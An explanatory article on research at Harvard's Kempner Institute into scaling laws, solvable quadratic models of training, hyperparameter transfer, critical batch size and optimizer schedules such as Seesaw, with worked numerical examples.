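# Deep learning theory, scaling and optimization research at Harvard's Kempner Institute

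## What does the Kempner Institute study about how AI models are trained?

Harvard University's Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence researches both brains and machines. Part of its work is on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Sham Kakade, a computer scientist who co-directs the institute, and Cengiz Pehlevan, an applied mathematician on its associate faculty, lead research on how this adjustment proceeds and how much of its outcome researchers can calculate beforehand.

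### The institute and its researchers

Harvard announced the institute in December 2021, with a $500 million gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. The gift is a 15-year commitment, according to Harvard Magazine's *Chan Zuckerberg Commits $500 Million to Harvard Neuroscience and AI Institute*. Kakade came from the University of Washington to run the institute with the neurobiologist Bernardo Sabatini. In an interview in Harvard SEAS's *New University-wide institute to integrate natural, artificial intelligence*, he said a university needed this much money because only the biggest industrial labs could still afford research on the largest models, and he wanted academics to be able to ask purely scientific questions at a similar scale.

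Much of the money therefore goes into computing. The institute opened officially in September 2022 and started its cluster in February 2023 with 144 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training, according to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Timeline* (2026). An expansion in spring 2026 brought the total to 1,144. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) reports that the cluster's speed is 1.79 exaFLOPS, or 1.79 billion billion operations per second, and that a single project can now reserve almost 400 of the most powerful chips without stopping everyone else's work. In the year before the expansion, members used more than 3 million GPU hours and kept the machines over 95 percent busy (Kempner Institute, *Annual Report*, 2025).

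Students and early-career fellows lead much of the work on training. Nikhil Vyas, a former Harvard postdoctoral researcher, and Depen Morwani, who did his doctoral research under Kakade and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, have focused on optimization. Hanlin Zhang led a study of how much data a model should process at each step. Blake Bordelon studied the mathematics of very large networks during his doctorate in Pehlevan's group. Alex Damian, a research fellow from 2025, studies the paths optimization algorithms take during training. Kakade and Pehlevan jointly supervise Alex Meterez. Vyas has since moved to OpenAI, Damian to MIT and Bordelon to the University of Texas at Austin.

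### One chance at a large run

Companies can rarely afford to train a very large model twice. Training occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and engineers must choose a number of settings before it begins. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supports his research, the deep learning theorist Jamie Simon compared these engineers to bridge builders. Nobody can build the Golden Gate Bridge ten times to find out which version stands, so engineers build a small one first. The small bridge is informative only if they know how stress and strain change with size. Simon described a similar problem in machine learning, where engineers find settings that work well on a small model but get poor results when they use them on a large one.

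### A small training run, step by step

A small language model might have 100 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They start out random. Its training text might contain 2 billion tokens, each a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,000.

At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and the model's overall loss is the average over many positions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. When the loss has fallen to 3.4, the model's uncertainty is about the same as if it spread its probability evenly over 30 tokens.

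To lower the loss, the training program computes a gradient. This is a list of 100 million numbers, one for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The program then moves every parameter the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the parameters at step t, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. If a parameter equals 0.500, its gradient entry is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.498. If the learning rate is too high, the parameters overshoot and the loss can rise sharply, but if it is too low, the training text runs out before the loss has fallen far.

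At each step, the program estimates the gradient from a batch of tokens, because computing it over all 2 billion would waste effort. With a batch size of 500,000 tokens, the run takes 4,000 steps. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the full gradient. Up to the critical batch size, doubling the batch can nearly halve the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, which saves time when many chips work in parallel. Beyond that size, adding more data to each batch helps little.

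The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. The formula above is the simplest one, gradient descent. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the parameters a little at each step. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.2 and another has a steady 0.002, gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by roughly the learning rate.

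Adam's division is a crude example of a preconditioner, which rescales the gradient to take larger steps in some directions and smaller steps in others. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) explains that Adam flattens a model's parameter matrices, which are two-dimensional grids, into one long list and ignores how the entries relate to each other. In *SOAP*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2025) tested the optimizer of that name, which uses the matrix structure, on models with 360 and 660 million parameters.

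Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute for this run is 6 × 100 million × 2 billion, or 1.2 × 10^18 operations (FLOPs). At its theoretical peak, the Kempner cluster can perform that many operations in under a second.

### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla ratio

When researchers train a series of such models, with more parameters or more tokens each time, the final losses tend to fall along a smooth curve. The usual formula for it is

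L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite data. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. Researchers obtain all five constants by fitting the formula to finished runs.

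This example uses invented constants to show how the formula behaves: E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 1,086 and a = b = 1/3. The exponents are close to those in published fits for language models.

| Parameters | Tokens | Model penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 0.86 | 0.86 | 3.42 |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.40 | 0.86 | 2.96 |
| 10 billion | 2 billion | 0.19 | 0.86 | 2.75 |
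| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2.07 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters divides the model penalty by the same factor, 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, which makes the relationship a power law. The absolute gains therefore shrink. With the data held fixed, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.46 and the next by only 0.21. With 2 billion tokens, no model of any size would get below a loss of 2.56, so reducing the loss further would require more data.

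A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between model size and training text. The small run could have used the same 1.2 × 10^18 operations on a model four times as large with a quarter of the text, but the formula gives that model a loss of 3.61, worse than 3.42. A model a quarter of the size with four times the text gives the same loss. The best split in this example is 20 tokens per parameter. That result depends on the invented value of B, but fits to real models have given a similar figure. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for a 2022 study and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. The ratio of about 20 to 1 is named after their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The ratio doesn't account for the cost of running a model after training, and developers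 who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text.

The same arithmetic shows that full-size experiments are infeasible for a university and take too much compute for anyone to run just to compare two learning rates. A run on the scale of Chinchilla takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, which would occupy the whole Kempner cluster for nearly four days at its theoretical peak, a speed real training never reaches. A model with ten times the parameters, trained at the same ratio of data to parameters, needs a hundred times the compute, or more than a year on the cluster.

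### Loss, settings and abilities

"Predicting a training run" can mean predicting the final loss, the best hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size), or what the finished model will be able to do, such as solve a certain kind of mathematics problem.

Several Kempner projects extend scaling laws, which predict a model's loss. A fitted law normally holds for one dataset, so David Brandfonbrener, then a research fellow, led a study comparing losses across datasets and found that simple shifted power laws relate them. Pehlevan and collaborators added numerical precision as a variable in the scaling-law formula. Both groups also work with solvable models, which are simplified versions of training that equations describe exactly. Kakade devoted an invited talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning to one of these models.

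Both groups study training settings. Kakade's group studies the optimizer and the batch over the course of training. Pehlevan's group studies what happens as a network becomes wider or deeper, with the aim of hyperparameter transfer, in which engineers tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. Apsel Lang (2026), in *Kempner Institute Co-Director's ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort*, quotes Pehlevan as saying that his own work shows how to carry the best choices across model sizes, and Kakade's shows how those choices arise from the dynamics of training. Loss forecasts also depend on this work, because if the settings get worse as the models grow, the large run's loss will not follow the curve predicted from the small runs.

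A model's abilities are harder to predict than its loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a skill that matters for only a few tokens can change a great deal while the average barely moves. According to the Kempner Institute, a team led by former research fellow Naomi Saphra looked for such hidden breakthroughs in language and synthetic tasks and found specific capabilities that appeared abruptly. Post-training also changes what a model can do after pretraining ends. One line of research addresses this problem directly by estimating capability boundaries, the benchmark scores that only the best few percent of models reach at a given amount of pretraining compute.

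### The search for a theory of deep learning

Engineers can use a fitted curve without knowing why it holds, but many theorists also want an explanation. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues) argued that one is on its way. The paper proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical theory of training modeled on physics. The theory would describe aggregate quantities such as the loss rather than individual parameters, much as the gas laws describe pressure without following each molecule. Researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every parameter and gradient, so the obstacle is the complexity of training rather than a lack of information.

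Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence, and research like the Kempner's appears in most of them. The first two are simplified settings that theorists can solve exactly and the limit of infinitely wide or deep networks, where the mathematics often becomes simpler. The next two are empirical regularities, above all scaling laws, and progress in separating the effects of one hyperparameter from those of another. The fifth is that different networks often end up behaving alike. Simon and colleagues are advocates and chose the evidence themselves. Daniel Kunin, one of the two lead authors, acknowledged to Imbue that they had left out other approaches to the theory.

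No author gives the Kempner Institute as an affiliation, and neither Kakade nor Pehlevan is among the fourteen. But Bordelon and Alexander Atanasov, who both list Harvard University, were students in Pehlevan's group, and Simon has published with Atanasov, Meterez and Pehlevan. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case. Kakade similarly told Apsel Lang that the bounds of optimization theory, his own field, have been "reassuring, but rarely predictive."

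Theory is of limited use for forecasting so far. Simon and colleagues compare the study of deep learning to physics, biology and psychology. They place their own work at the level of physics and a model's capabilities under psychology, the level furthest from it. Even at the level of physics, no existing theory can reliably calculate the exponents a and b from the data and the network's design in realistic settings, although some recent work has made a start. Simon and colleagues regard that calculation as a decisive test for any explanation of scaling laws. For now, researchers still have to train small models to measure the exponents.

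## Can simple mathematical models predict how training goes?

The simplest useful model of training is gradient descent on a quadratic loss, which is shaped like a bowl. In one dimension the loss is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature, which is larger for a steeper bowl. The gradient is λx, so each step with learning rate η multiplies x by the same factor, 1 − ηλ.

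If λ is 10 and η is 0.1, the factor is 0 and one step reaches the minimum. If η is 0.25, the factor is −1.5, and each step overshoots by more than the last. An error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. Training is stable only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ, which is 0.2 here.

A real model has millions of directions, each with its own curvature. The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are these directions, and its eigenvalues are their curvatures. The direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate, so the model learns slowly along flat directions. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the error along a direction of curvature 0.1 shrinks by 1 percent per step and takes about 69 steps to halve.

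### From many directions to a power law

Suppose the directions are ordered from steepest to flattest, and the curvature of direction i is proportional to i^(−α), where the capacity exponent α measures how fast the curvatures fall. Suppose also that the excess loss in direction i, the loss that training could still remove there, is proportional to i^(−β), where β is the source exponent. The larger β is, the more the error is concentrated in a few steep directions rather than spread into the flat ones.

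After t steps, gradient descent has removed nearly all the error in directions with curvature well above 1/(ηt) and has barely touched the rest. The boundary lies near direction k, where k grows as t^(1/α). The remaining loss is the sum of i^(−β) over all directions beyond k. If β is above 1, that sum shrinks as k^(−(β−1)), which gives

excess loss ∝ t^(−(β−1)/α)

The error in each direction decays exponentially, and the power law appears only in the sum over many directions that decay at different speeds. With α = 1.25 and β = 1.5, the exponent is 0.4, so training for ten times as many steps reduces the excess loss by a factor of about 2.5. If β is 1 or less, the sum over infinitely many directions is infinite and the derivation fails.

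### Pehlevan's solvable models

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) added model size and amount of data to this analysis. The target is a weighted sum of a very large number of features, with curvatures and errors that follow the two power laws. The trained model receives only N random mixtures of those features and learns one weight per mixture from P examples. The full set of features represents an infinitely wide network, and the N mixtures a finite one. The features stay fixed during training, a simplification that theorists call the lazy regime.

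For large systems, equations give the loss throughout training. The scarcest resource, whether training time t, width N or the amount of data P, limits how many directions the model can learn. That number is about t^(1/α) when time is scarcest, and proportional to N or P when width or data is. Except on very easy tasks, the loss then falls as follows.

| Scarce resource | Excess loss | With α = 1.25, β = 1.5 |
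|---|---|---|
| Training steps t | t^(−(β−1)/α) | t^(−0.4) |
| Model size N | N^(−(β−1)) | N^(−0.5) |
| Examples P | P^(−(β−1)) | P^(−0.5) |

If every batch contains fresh data, the number of examples is no longer a limit, and compute C is proportional to N times t. Under the best split, N grows as C^(1/(1+α)) and t as C^(α/(1+α)). In the example, a developer with a hundred times the compute should use a model 7.7 times as large and train it for 13 times as many steps. Bordelon and colleagues compare this to the Chinchilla fits, in which training time also grows slightly faster than model size.

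They also measured the exponents in an image-recognition network before training and found α of about 2.0 and β of about 1.15. With these values, the formula predicts that the loss will fall as C^(−0.05). Networks with frozen features followed that curve, but ordinary networks improved much faster because they change their features as they learn.

The sequel, *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024), lets the model strengthen useful features. With fixed features, the time exponent is r = (β−1)/α. Feature learning raises it to 2r/(1+r) when r is below 1 and leaves it unchanged when r is above 1. An exponent of 0.4 becomes 0.57, for example, and a very small one nearly doubles. On the harder tasks, where r is below 1, the features keep growing throughout training, so the model learns the flat directions sooner than their original curvature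 would allow.

The exponent for model size doesn't change, and this alters the best way to divide compute between model size and training steps. In the same example, a hundredfold increase in compute is now best used to train a model 12 times as large for 8.6 times as many steps. The best split now favors larger models over longer training, although the data and the task are the same.

The new exponents matched results from small networks that fitted curves on a circle and networks that classified a million synthetic handwritten digits. On a harder image dataset, the network improved as predicted at first, then faster. The theory also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, while language models use a different loss and optimizers such as Adam.

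### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

The other aim of Pehlevan's group is hyperparameter transfer, which is difficult because the best learning rate changes as a model grows under the usual parameterization. A neuron adds up signals from all D neurons in the layer below. Adam changes each of the neuron's D weights by roughly the learning rate, η, and because the gradient depends on those same signals, the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. The sum therefore changes in proportion to ηD. Doubling the width doubles the effect of the same learning rate, so the best learning rate falls by about half.

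A set of rules called maximal update parameterization (μP) divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the network's width and adjusts the size of the initial weights. The best base learning rate then stays nearly constant as the width changes, according to *Power Lines* (2025).

Depth causes a similar problem. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running total, so a network with twice as many layers makes twice as many additions. CompleteP, which Nolan Dey, Bordelon, Pehlevan and colleagues developed, multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/L in a network with L layers and adjusts the optimizer's settings to match. Earlier rules used 1/√L, which keeps the signals from growing too large, but the best learning rate can still change with depth. Dey and colleagues measured compute savings of 12 to 34 percent over the best previous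 method.

Many recent models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Hyperparameter transfer is harder in these models because the number of experts, their size and the router can all change along with width and depth. The group's list of papers, Harvard's *Publications*, includes an ICML 2026 paper by Jiang, Bordelon, Pehlevan and Hanin that extends hyperparameter transfer to these layers, and another ICML 2026 paper that extends CompleteP to reinforcement learning.

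These rules keep the settings stable across many network shapes, but they don't determine which shape is best. Developers often increase width and depth in proportion, but no theory has shown that this is the best use of compute. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, which appeared at a 2026 conference, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) studied this question in a simplified transformer. The model receives input-output pairs in its prompt and must infer the linear rule that connects them without changing its parameters.

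The value of depth turned out to depend on the variety of the training tasks. If the inputs have the same statistics in every prompt, the model can memorize those statistics, and with long prompts a single layer does as well as many. That solution breaks when the statistics change. If they vary from prompt to prompt, the model needs a general procedure, and extra layers help even with unlimited examples. The loss then has separate terms for training time, width, depth and prompt length:

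L = c₁t^(−β₁) + c₂N^(−β₂) + c₃L^(−β₃) + c₄P^(−β₄)

On the right-hand side, N is the width, L the depth and P the number of examples in the prompt, and each term has its own constant and exponent. The best depth grows as a power of the width, with an exponent that depends on the data. This goes further than the 2024 models, which used a single number for the network's size. But the result is for linear attention, which is simpler than the attention in real language models, so engineers can't yet use it to choose the number of layers.

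### Approximating a real training run

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the quadratic model on actual language model pretraining, which is far more complex than a simplified network with two or three power laws. They trained a model with 150 million parameters, excluding the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers, on 3 billion tokens of web text. They used batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, and tuned the learning rate for each batch size.

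The researchers saved a checkpoint at every tenth of training and built two approximations of the model around each one. The first treats the network's outputs as linear functions of the parameters but keeps the usual loss. The second also replaces the loss with a quadratic. They trained each approximation on the next tenth of the tokens, with the same optimizer state and learning-rate schedule as the original run. They then put the resulting parameters into the real model and compared its loss with that of the original run.

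An approximation passed as long as its error was at most 10 percent of the real improvement since the checkpoint. For example, if the real loss had fallen by 0.10, the approximation had to come within 0.01. The table shows how long each approximation kept passing, as a percentage of the full token budget, with a maximum of 10 percent.

| Starting checkpoint | Quadratic, batch 1 | Quadratic, batch 64 | Quadratic, batch 1,024 | Linearized network, batch 64 |
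|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At batch size 64, the quadratic approximation was useless when started from the halfway checkpoint, but it stayed accurate for about 250 million tokens when started from the 90 percent checkpoint. Both approximations failed almost immediately when started early in training, which is when most of the fall in loss happens.

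The agreement late in training is probably due in part to the learning rate. These runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its peak by the end, so the parameters move less and a local approximation is more accurate. When Meterez and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights, the approximations tracked the real run very poorly. They suspect that instability is involved but have not established the cause.

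### Measuring the curvature

The Hessian of a model with 150 million parameters has more than 10^16 entries, too many to store. Meterez and colleagues instead used Lanczos quadrature, which multiplies the matrix by a sequence of vectors and uses the products to reconstruct the distribution of eigenvalues. With 1,200 multiplications per estimate, they could resolve curvatures down to about a millionth of the largest. The vectors for one checkpoint took up 750 gigabytes across 16 high-end GPUs.

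They measured the full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the curvature that remains when the network is linearized. The quadratic approximation uses the Gauss-Newton matrix because it has no negative eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue would let the approximate loss fall forever. At the two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum had two parts. The first was a set of steep directions, about as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary, that lay mostly in the final layer, which produces the token probabilities. The second was a long tail of smaller eigenvalues that followed a power law and was spread over the whole network. The tail had the same shape at every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling. Its capacity exponent was about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the full Hessian.

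The omission of negative curvature does matter, however. Cai, Huang and colleagues (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026) found negative curvature throughout pretraining in language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They treat it as a separate way for the quadratic approximation to fail, whatever the learning rate.

### Training at the edge of stability

Earlier research found that when every step uses the whole dataset, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. Theorists call this the edge of stability. With small batches, noise can make training unstable well before the curvature reaches that limit. Suppose the average curvature is 10, but each example has a curvature of either 0 or 20, and η is 0.15, which is below the full-batch limit of 0.2. With one example per batch, each step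 multiplies the error by 1 or −2, so the squared error grows by a factor of 2.5 on average. With four examples per batch, the curvatures partly average out, and the squared error shrinks by about 19 percent per step on average.

To find how close real training is to this boundary, Meterez and colleagues froze the quadratic and Adam's rescaling at several checkpoints. They then ran gradient descent with the learning rate and batch size multiplied by factors from 1/4 to 4, using ten random orderings of the data. The original settings sometimes diverged, but halving the learning rate always restored stability. They concluded that most of training takes place within a factor of 2 of the boundary. At batch sizes 1 and 64, stability depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, as it would if noise caused the instability. At batch size 1,024, only the learning rate mattered.

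Once the rescaling was frozen, rare tokens and nearly inactive neurons caused huge steps, so the researchers removed the most extreme 1 percent of sequences. Without that filter, nearly all settings diverged.

### A source exponent below 1

The source exponent β is the measurement most relevant to scaling laws. Meterez and colleagues found values between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the full Hessian, while much of the theory assumes a value above 1. If β were 1.5, the 100 steepest directions would account for about 92 percent of the excess loss, whereas if it were 0.15 across the whole spectrum, the steepest 1 percent of directions would account for only about 2 percent.

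The standard formula doesn't work for these values, α = 0.96 and β = 0.15, because the exponent (β−1)/α is negative, which would mean that the loss rises as training continues. According to Meterez and colleagues, a problem with β below 1 behaves as if it had a finite number of directions. The error left over from the starting point eventually decays exponentially, and the noise from random batches shrinks as 1/T over T steps if the weights are averaged. They fitted the loss in their own runs and found an exponent close to 1 in nearly all of them, as this account predicts. Published scaling laws, which compare separate runs of many sizes, have data exponents nearer to one-third.

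The measurement doesn't refute the 2024 models, because they describe features at the start of training, while the reported source exponents come from a model at the end, after training has removed much of the error in the steep directions. It does show that the power law in a scaling curve can't be derived directly from the local quadratic late in a run. An explanation based on the quadratic would have to track how the features and curvatures change during training, and the quadratic is least accurate early, when they change most.

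Other researchers explain the origin of scaling laws differently. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the scaling exponent for limited data from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context grows. Their formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the results of training on two text datasets. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) obtained scaling laws from random walks on graphs, even when the correlations in the data did not follow a power law. A power law in the data may therefore be sufficient for a scaling law without being necessary.

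### Which run will win, and by how much?

In July 2026, on the occasion of his invited ICML talk, Kakade told Apsel Lang that the quadratic model forecasts pretraining and "tells you which run will win, and by how much." He presented the measurements on the 150-million-parameter model in a second talk there.

Meterez and colleagues note that they tested only one model size, architecture and optimizer, and that their quadratic approximation fits poorly early in training and with a constant learning rate. Building the approximation also requires a checkpoint from the real run, and the version that works best needs one from 90 percent of the way through training. Researchers can therefore use it to explain a run in progress, but not to choose between runs they haven't started.

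Apsel Lang also reports that the predictions continued to hold as models and datasets grew, but does not name the paper behind this claim. The abstract of the ICML talk, *How Far Can Quadratics Take Us?*, lists several results. One of the papers, *Compute Efficiency and Serial Runtime Tradeoffs for Stochastic Momentum Methods* (Morwani, Meterez and colleagues, 2026), could not be the basis because its only experiments are on synthetic regression. The most likely sources are a study of critical batch size by Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, which used models from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and a study of learning-rate schedules.

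The second paper, *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026), uses a quadratic model. In this model, lowering the learning rate mainly suppresses noise, and averaging the weights over recent steps can do the same. A developer could then keep the learning rate constant and stop at any time. The researchers tested this on a model with 150 million parameters, using up to 32 times the Chinchilla amount of data, and one with 300 million, using up to 16 times. They compared one continuous run with separate cosine runs, each tuned for its own length. With settings chosen at 4 times the Chinchilla amount, the smaller model's loss in the continuous run stayed within about 0.005 of the best cosine run up to 32 times. The larger model's loss was lower than with cosine at every later point.

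They also tested the prediction that lowering the learning rate should no longer help when the batch is very large, because there is little noise to suppress. At a batch size of 4,096, the constant learning rate with averaging did generally beat a cosine schedule on runs longer than the Chinchilla amount.

This is good evidence that the quadratic can predict which schedule will do well. It is weak evidence that the quadratic can predict how large the advantage will be, because the theorem gives rates only up to unknown constants and the two models differ in size by just a factor of two. The theorem also assumes that both exponents are above 1, unlike the values later measured in the 150-million-parameter model. The practical advice worked anyway, so it may not depend on those assumptions.

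The strongest support for numerical forecasts comes from outside Harvard. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fit seven parameters of an idealized quadratic to the losses of small runs, without measuring a Hessian. They then predict the loss of a larger run from its model size, batch size and number of steps. Their predictions were more accurate than the Chinchilla formula's at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs. Their quadratic uses plain stochastic gradient descent, but it was still accurate enough to describe networks trained with Adam.

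## How large should a batch be, and which optimizer should be used?

Training steps must run one after another because each gradient depends on the parameters from the previous step. But within a step, many chips can each compute the gradient for their own share of the batch and then average the results. A developer with more chips can therefore finish sooner by using larger batches, but only up to the critical batch size.

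### Measuring the critical batch size

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines this limit precisely. The baseline is the batch size that reaches the lowest loss for a given model and amount of data. With perfect scaling, doubling the batch size would halve the number of steps needed to reach the same loss. The critical batch size is the largest batch that needs at most 20 percent more steps than perfect scaling would require.

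For example, a run on 3.07 billion tokens takes about 23,400 steps with batches of 256 sequences, each 512 tokens long. A batch of 2,048 sequences is eight times as large, so with perfect scaling the run would take about 2,930 steps. That batch is within the limit if the run reaches the same loss in no more than about 3,516 steps. At the limit, the run uses 20 percent more data and compute than it would with perfect scaling.

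The researchers trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text, and counted the steps each batch size needed to reach a target loss. The usual schedules lower the learning rate toward a planned end, but the researchers didn't know in advance when a run would reach its target, so they kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights. This method matched the usual schedules and did best with large batches.

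They then fitted the number of steps as *a* + *b*/*B*, where *B* is the batch size. Larger batches shrink the second term, but training still takes at least *a* steps. The critical batch size follows from the ratio of *b* to *a*.

When the data grew in proportion to the model, at the Chinchilla ratio, the fit was

B* = 93.20 N^0.47

where N is the number of parameters in millions and B* is the critical batch size in sequences of 512 tokens. When the researchers held the data at 3.07 billion tokens, the fit was

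B* = 621.34 N^0.087

| Parameters | B*, data grows with the model | B*, data fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 750 | 910 |
| 302 million | 1,360 | 1,020 |
| 1.2 billion | 2,610 | 1,150 |

The largest model is 14 times the size of the smallest. Its critical batch size is about 3.5 times as large if the data grows too, but only 1.26 times as large if the data stays the same. A third experiment kept the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data from 0.28 to 4 times the Chinchilla amount, and the critical batch size rose with the data. Sequence length and the choice between a wider and a deeper model made little difference.

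Larger runs can therefore use more chips at once, but they still take longer. A model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times the data, could use a batch 8.7 times as large if the first fit held at that scale, but it would need 11.5 times as many steps.

### Why data matters more than model size

The weak effect of model size fits the theory of very wide networks. Under maximal update parameterization, a network's behavior during training approaches a limit as its width grows. Beyond some width, two networks trained on the same data with the same batch size have nearly the same loss at every step. If this holds for every batch size, the critical batch size must stop growing with width.

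To study the effect of data, Zhang and colleagues analyzed linear regression trained by gradient descent on random batches, with averaged weights. For a fixed amount of data, the error depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio. A high ratio moves the model farther from its starting point but leaves more noise in the result. When noise is the main source of error, the best ratio falls as the data grows. A developer could lower the ratio by reducing the learning rate or raising the batch size, but raising the batch size takes fewer steps.

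When the source exponent β lies between the capacity exponent α and 2α + 1, the critical batch size grows as D^(1−α/β), where D is the amount of data. With α = 1.25 and β = 1.5, a hundredfold increase in data raises the critical batch size about 2.2-fold. If β is no larger than α, the critical batch size is one example, regardless of the amount of data.

The proof assumes both exponents are above 1, unlike the values measured in the 150-million-parameter model. It shows how the critical batch size can grow, but it does not explain the measured exponent of 0.47.

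### Does the critical batch size change during a run?

The limit on batch size changes during training, so a single number can't describe a whole run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training from checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, using several batch sizes for each checkpoint. After 2 billion more tokens, they identified the largest batch size whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss for smaller ones. This batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar, which extends the finding about model size to 7 billion parameters.

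The plateau is harder to reconcile with the earlier fits, in which the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. Merrill and colleagues tried to derive this square-root growth from their own curves but could not tell whether it follows. They also found that a popular shortcut, which estimates the critical batch size from how much the gradient varies between examples, gave estimates that were too low by several orders of magnitude.

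They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that started at 1,024 documents and doubled twice. This took 43 percent fewer steps than a constant batch of 1,024, and the final loss was slightly lower, at 2.543 against 2.549. But the constant batch had the lower loss on the correct answers to a set of benchmark questions.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, challenge the concept of a critical batch size. In the standard theory, a larger batch always needs more data to reach a given loss. But when they trained models with up to 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate, small batches needed less data to reach a high loss, while large batches needed less to reach a low one. They replace the critical batch size with the smallest batch that can reach a target loss and the batch that reaches it with the least data.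 Both grow as the target loss falls.

This conflicts less with the Harvard result than it seems. Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size and did not average the weights. Under those conditions, small batches leave noise that eventually stops the loss from falling. The Harvard group tuned the learning rate and averaged the weights, which removes much of that noise. All three groups still found that longer training makes larger batches worthwhile.

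### Seesaw: a larger batch instead of a lower learning rate

A larger batch can reduce noise just as a lower learning rate does. In plain gradient descent, two steps with half the learning rate have about the same effect as one step with the full learning rate and twice the batch. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) adapts this exchange to Adam. Whenever the original schedule would halve the learning rate, Seesaw instead divides it by √2 and doubles the batch size.

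The √2 arises because Adam divides its step by the size of recent gradients. When noise dominates, doubling the batch shrinks the gradient by a factor of √2, so the step grows by the same factor. Seesaw's lower learning rate cancels this increase. A more aggressive schedule that kept the learning rate constant would double the effective learning rate each time it quadrupled the batch. Such schedules did worse in tests on a model with 150 million parameters.

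The batch grows by the same factor by which the cosine schedule would have cut the learning rate, so the number of steps is proportional to the average height of the cosine curve, which is 2/π, or 64 percent, of its peak. The saving can be at most 36.3 percent, and it measured about 36 percent on models with 150, 300 and 600 million parameters. At the critical batch size, the 600-million-parameter model ended with a loss of 2.7132, compared with 2.7128 for the cosine schedule. Total compute is unchanged, so a developer saves time only with enough chips to process the larger batches in parallel.

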